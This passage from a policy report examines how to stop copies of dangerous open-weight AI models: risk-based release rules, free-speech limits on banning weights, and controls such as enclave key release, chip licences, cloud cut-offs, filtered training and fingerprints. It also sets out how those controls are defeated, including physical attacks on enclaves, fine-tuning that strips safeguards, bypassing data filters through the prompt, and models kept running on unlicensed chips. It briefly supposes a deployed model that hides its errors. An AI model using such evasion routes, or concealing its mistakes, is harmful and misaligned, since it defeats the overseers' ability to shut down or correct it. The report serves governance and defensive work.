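Each developer could truthfully say that it had added very little danger. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning and recommended considering a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal danger. Otherwise, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone else. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the test of exploiting software flaws, so Moonshot could argue that releasing a model that scored 81% added no danger.

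Comparing test scores can also understate the added risk. Kimi K2 takes up about a terabyte and needs expensive hardware, while gpt-oss-120b is about a fifteenth of that size. Even if the two were equally good at biology, gpt-oss would give many more people access to that ability. OpenAI listed ease of use among the factors it had not measured. However, it did not retrain the rival models for harmful uses, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they already were and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

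A sensible rule would consider both how dangerous a model is and whether a similar one is already available. Developers could freely publish models below the danger limit. Above that limit, a similar model should count in a developer's favour only if it is as easy to obtain, run and alter. A regulator might then allow the release, because a ban would achieve nothing, but should not raise the limit for the next model.

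### Is publishing weights protected speech?

An American law against publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. No court seems to have decided whether weights are speech. The closest precedents concern encryption programs, which the government once restricted as weapons.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The full court withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

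The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the code's practical function may justify regulating it more than ordinary speech.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how a restriction on publishing code can survive a First Amendment challenge. The Second Circuit accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. Courts review such laws under intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to have a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to avoid restricting much more speech than it needs to.

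Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. A programmer can learn how Bernstein's program works by reading it, but nobody can learn what a developer thinks from the numbers that make up a model. Rozenshtein argued in a 2024 Lawfare essay that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. A developer could correctly answer that researchers learn from studying weights, but most people download them to run the model.

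It could also argue that weights deserve protection because of what they produce. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) argues that the First Amendment generally protects what AI models write, largely because people have a right to receive information. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues the opposite. Even if the outputs are protected, a ban on publishing weights would still let people get the model's answers through a hosted service.

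A narrow law would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. It could cover only models that exceed a published danger threshold, apply regardless of the opinions a model expresses, and allow the developer to share the weights privately with researchers. If the developer needed permission before publishing, officials should have to decide quickly and a court should be able to review a refusal promptly, since the lack of such protections counted heavily against the government in Bernstein's case. A ban on all large open-weight models would be much more vulnerable because it would include many models that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

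The First Amendment could also complicate a ban on foreign weights. Moonshot has no First Amendment right to publish from Beijing, but Americans may have a right to receive what it publishes. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A ban on downloading Kimi would be easier to defend if it were based on the model's ability to break into computers than on fear of Chinese propaganda, so officials who gave both reasons would weaken their case.

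## Technical controls that stay with a copy

A ban on publishing dangerous weights would not affect the copies that people already hold. Limiting those copies requires controlling the file, the chips that run it, or what the model learned in training. Engineers have proposed encrypting the weights, licensing chips, cutting off rented computing power, training models to resist misuse, and using fingerprints to identify copies. Encryption is the most useful of these today because it can let a developer shut down a copy in a customer's building. But nothing now in use can stop a decrypted copy that someone runs on their own chips.

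### Encrypted weights and secure enclaves

Ordinary encryption protects a file only while it is in storage. To run a model, the customer's machine has to decrypt the weights, and the customer can then copy them. Some methods can calculate with encrypted numbers directly, but *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, judged them too immature for large AI models.

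Developers can protect a model's weights by running it in a *secure enclave*, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts with keys that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The processor can use the weights inside the enclave, but the administrator cannot copy them. A frontier model needs several chips, so the connections between them need the same protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide it, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.

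Before sending the key, the developer uses *remote attestation* to get evidence that the enclave is real and runs the right program. The hardware calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result, and the developer can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer. If anyone changes the program, the hash changes too.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes 12 steps, which come down to these:

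1. The developer encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The customer starts the approved program inside an enclave, next to the encrypted file.
3. A key server sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns the number in a signed report on its hardware and software, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The key server rejects the report if it shows unexpected firmware, say, or a disabled security feature.
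5. If the report passes, the server sends the key. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and begins to answer requests.

Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer decides when the key server may release the key, the customer decides what data goes in and out, and whoever runs the machines can still turn them off. If the customer runs the machines, either side can stop the copy without the other's consent. The Pentagon did not want Anthropic to have this power.

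### A customer's copy whose key expires

Suppose a bank runs a model this way on its own servers. On Monday the servers start, pass the checks and receive the key. On Wednesday the developer disables the key after discovering that the model hides some of its errors.

Disabling the key may not stop the faulty model on the bank's servers. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* states that after a developer disables a key, decryption fails "during boot or startup". The servers have already started, so the model could keep running until somebody restarts them, which might be weeks later.

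To stop it sooner, the developer has to write an expiry rule into the program inside the enclave. For example, the program could request permission from the key server every few hours and erase the weights from memory after 24 hours without a reply. The bank could not remove this rule, because the altered program would have a different hash and the key server would reject it. The developer could then stop the copy by Thursday without entering the bank's network.

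However, with a 24-hour permission, the bank's fraud checks would also stop if the developer's key server failed for more than a day. A 30-day permission would protect the bank from longer outages but would let a dangerous model run for up to a month. The developer and the bank can choose any period in between, but more protection from outages means a slower shutdown.

Mithril Security, a French startup, has worked with the Future of Life Institute to build a prototype in which a model's owner leases it to a borrower who runs it on Intel hardware. According to Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, the owner wants weights that the borrower cannot access, reliable reports of how much computing the borrower does, and an off switch that the borrower cannot remove.

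Companies already sell the underlying protection. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use it to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and that Google's Gemini is available in preview on customers' own hardware with similar protection. Anthropic is still researching and building its own system, and its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of its weights as one reason. These companies mostly promote the technology for keeping secrets, not for shutting models down.

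Speed is not a serious obstacle. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a slowdown of less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

### How enclaves fail

The customer has the machine, and physical access can defeat an enclave. In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a computer's processor and its memory to work out secret keys from the traffic. SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's attestation. An ordinary machine could then pass as an enclave, and the developer's server would send the key to a computer where the customer could copy the weights. Intel (2025) replied that its protection was never meant to cover such physical attacks.

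A bank is unlikely to attack its own servers, but a company secretly working for a foreign intelligence service might. A developer should therefore choose customers almost as carefully as if it were giving them the weights, at least for its most dangerous models.

Attackers can also look for a bug in the program inside the enclave, or bribe an administrator of the key server. For very risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs the key. This makes theft harder, but it is hard to combine with a permission that the program must renew every day.

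Encryption also fails if an unencrypted copy exists anywhere else, because a thief could take that copy and disabling the key would not affect it. Developers usually train a model outside an enclave, so they have an unencrypted copy when training ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying it once the encrypted version is ready, or training inside an enclave from the start. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes training inside an enclave as possible in principle.

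### Chips that need a licence

A chip licence applies to the hardware, so it could in theory stop a stolen copy that nobody can find. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed giving every AI chip for data centres a security module that blocks the chip unless it has a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator.

That April Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, described a version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip:

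1. The chip's owner obtains a licence, a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace its work).
2. The chip checks the signature, its own identity number and whether it has used the licence before.
3. It runs normally while counting down the cycles.
4. At zero it stops until the owner supplies another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second, it would last:

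10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days

The regulator can shut down a chip by no longer issuing licences, so it doesn't need to send an off signal. The chip stops within a week even if it has no internet connection. But an owner who had saved up 50 licences could keep the chip running for almost a year. To prevent this, Petrie suggested that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

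Petrie estimated that a robust version might take six months to develop, and thought that Nvidia's H100 chip already had the necessary security features. Its main weakness is that someone with the right equipment could tamper with the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposed building thousands of separate security circuits into each new chip, each controlling some essential function. An attacker would have to disable most of them without breaking the chip. They would take up little room:

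10,000 circuits × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion

Other designs put the control beside the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof box that holds the chip and a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. An earlier report on the same idea, *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), suggested having the box release weights only in encrypted form. This would prevent many thefts, whereas a licence only limits what the thief can do afterwards. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, instead proposes an outside monitor that sends the hardware a 64-byte message to slow or stop the chip. That could be much faster than waiting for a licence to run out, but a thief could block the message by disconnecting the machine.

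None of these designs seems to have reached commercial AI chips. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that existing versions still needed hardening. Owners of chips already in use would also have to install the new firmware.

Licences may also be a poor way to stop one copy. Petrie's 2025 design aims to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, enough to train a large model. Running a model takes far fewer. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of a one-terabyte model would need:

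1,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 12.5, or 13 chips

A thief who unlocked 20 chips in a laboratory could run the stolen model even though the licensing system had worked as Petrie intended.

### When the licensing system is the target

A licensing system would put much power in one place. If an attacker stole the key that signs licences, every chip in the system could run without permission. If an attacker destroyed every copy of that key, Petrie warns, the chips would stop permanently. Cutting the network for long enough would also stop them. Licences apply whichever model a chip is running, so a hospital whose chips stopped would lose its harmless software along with the dangerous model.

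Petrie proposes backup keys in different countries, licences that last for days, and a rule that several organisations must sign each licence. If any two of three regulators could sign, a thief would need two keys, and the regulators could still issue licences if one key were lost. The design is sensible, but it does not protect chip owners from regulators who agree to abuse their power. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* raises the possibility that repressive governments could shut down projects they dislike. A foreign customer who saw Fable 5 become unavailable in June 2026 would also have good reason to avoid chips that need the US government's permission every week.

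American lawmakers have concentrated on the less ambitious aim of finding smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting smuggling. A March 2026 committee version, quoted in *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), sets the deadline at one year after the act becomes law. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. It might choose regular inspections, though Rehman points out that smugglers could move the chips before an inspector arrived. It might instead choose a "ping", in which a chip answers a signal from a known server. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the signal, the chip can be no more than about 1,500 kilometres from the server, because nothing travels faster than light.

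The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Rep. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had privately agreed they could meet the requirements. In November 2026 Congress was considering adding the bill to its annual defence bill. Tracking a chip's location does not stop the chip from running, but a future licensing body would need that information to decide which licences to renew.

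### Cutting off rented computing power

Cloud companies can already stop a copy running on their machines, even if the customer objects. Someone first has to give the company evidence that a customer is running a stolen or banned model. Its staff then identify the account, save the disks for investigators, stop the machines and block the customer. They can also warn other cloud companies. The power belongs to the cloud company, though a court may be able to order it to act.

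Finding the machines could take months, though stopping them might take minutes. Thirteen chips fit in two ordinary servers, and a large cloud company has a huge number of servers. Even the customer checks in SB 1047 would have missed someone who rented only two.

Secure enclaves make stolen models harder to find. They prevent the cloud company from reading what a customer's machine holds in memory, so a thief can rent one and hide a model in it. The company can still turn the machine off, but it needs some other sign that the machine holds a stolen model.

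Developers can watch their own copies of a model much more closely than a cloud company can watch a customer's. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face breach OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

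A thief can also move to another cloud company, possibly in a country that ignores American requests, or buy the two servers. Closing an account still helps because it interrupts an attack and may reveal who paid. If nobody can find the machines, the businesses under attack can cancel any passwords and keys the model has obtained. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials. The model keeps running but loses access to the systems it was using.

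### Tamper-resistant training

Ordinary safety training leaves most of a model's harmful abilities intact, so fine-tuning can cheaply bring them back. Tamper-resistant training tries to make the fine-tuning itself fail. The developer repeatedly does the following:

1. It makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would.
2. It measures how much harmful ability the attack has restored.
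3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would restore less.
4. It trains the original on harmless material too, so that it remains useful.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one round of adjustments to the weights. But Qi, Wei and colleagues later found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat such safeguards. The developer has to guess in advance how people will attack the model, while an attacker with the weights can try one method after another.

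### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The researchers searched the training data for terms connected with biological weapons, used a classifier to check the documents they found, and removed those it flagged. They compared models trained on the filtered data with models trained on unfiltered data.

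The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

This is the best result so far for a safeguard that stays in published weights, but the attack was cheap. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the longest attack needed:

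6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

At $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, that would cost about $12. The true cost would be higher, since chips never work at full efficiency, but it would hardly deter anyone. The attacker's main difficulty would be getting 300 million tokens of suitable text. A state weapons programme could probably collect them, but a novice might never do so.

*Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could use the missing information when researchers put it in the prompt, which is a simpler way around the filter. A model with a search tool could therefore look up some of what the developer had removed, so filtering works best when the dangerous documents are hard to find.

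Evidence from larger models is less encouraging. Filtering had little apparent effect on gpt-oss's biology skills, though that was a weak test because about half the data remained. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, kept most of its new hacking ability despite Moonshot AI's filtering. Hacking may be especially hard to filter out because it depends less on particular facts than making a pathogen does, and more on general programming skill, which the developer wants the model to have.

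Neither kind of training gives anyone a switch to use after release.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a feature of a model that survives when someone renames or modifies it. Unlike a watermark, which the developer has to add before the model leaves its control, a fingerprint can help with a theft that nobody had prepared for.

If investigators have the suspect file, they can compare its weights with the original's. *SELF* (2025) does this using mathematical properties of the weights. If they can only send the suspect model questions, they have to compare answers. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), the developer finds prompts that make its own model consistently prefer one token to another, then counts how many of those preferences the suspect shares. To decide how many matches are enough, it first tries the prompts on unrelated models. In tests on about 700 suspect models,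 the method did better than earlier ones.

Heavy modification can still hide a model's origin. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that extensive further training, or cutting out whole parts of a model, can greatly change the features that weight-based fingerprints rely on. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identified 76 derivatives very accurately from how they represent refusals internally, but the method is vulnerable when someone has deliberately broken the model's safety training, which criminals are particularly likely to have done.

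False matches matter too. Suppose a hosting site checks one million models, ten of which derive from a stolen one, and the test wrongly matches one unrelated model in 1,000:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 false matches

Even if the test finds all ten stolen models, about 99% of its matches will be wrong. A match is therefore a good reason to investigate a file, but not to delete it automatically. Nobody can fingerprint a privately run copy that outsiders cannot query.

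### The methods compared on three copies

The table assumes that the customer's enclave is working, that the thief has already decrypted the stolen copy, and that anyone can download the published copy.

| Method | Copy in a customer's enclave | Stolen, decrypted copy | Published copy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | The developer can stop it by withholding the key | No effect | No effect | On sale; expiring permissions are less established |
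| Chip licences | Could stop it, along with everything else on the chips | Could stop it, but only on licensed chips | Could stop it, but only on licensed chips | Research |
| Cloud cut-off | Works if a cloud company hosts it | Works once somebody finds it | Works against known users of rented machines | In use |
| Tamper-resistant training | Adds little, since the customer cannot reach the weights | Slows some attacks | Slows some attacks | Research |
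| Data filtering | Limits what the model knows | Limits what it knows until someone retrains it | Limits what it knows until someone retrains it | In use, with mixed results |
| Fingerprints | Rarely needed, since the developer knows where it is | Can help to find it | Can identify disguised derivatives | Mostly research |

The best response to a stolen copy available today combines a model fingerprint with help from a cloud company. If the thief sells access to the model, the developer can buy an account, test the answers for the fingerprint and report a match to the company renting out the machines. If the thief runs the model privately on two purchased servers, the developer cannot test it and has no cloud company to contact. Only a chip licence could stop that copy, and only if the thief's chips required one.

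Once a model has been published, cutting off cloud services mainly affects businesses that would probably have obeyed a legal order anyway. Filtering the training data affects everyone who downloads the model, including people nobody can identify, but the developer has to decide what to remove before training begins, when it knows least about what the finished model will be able to do.
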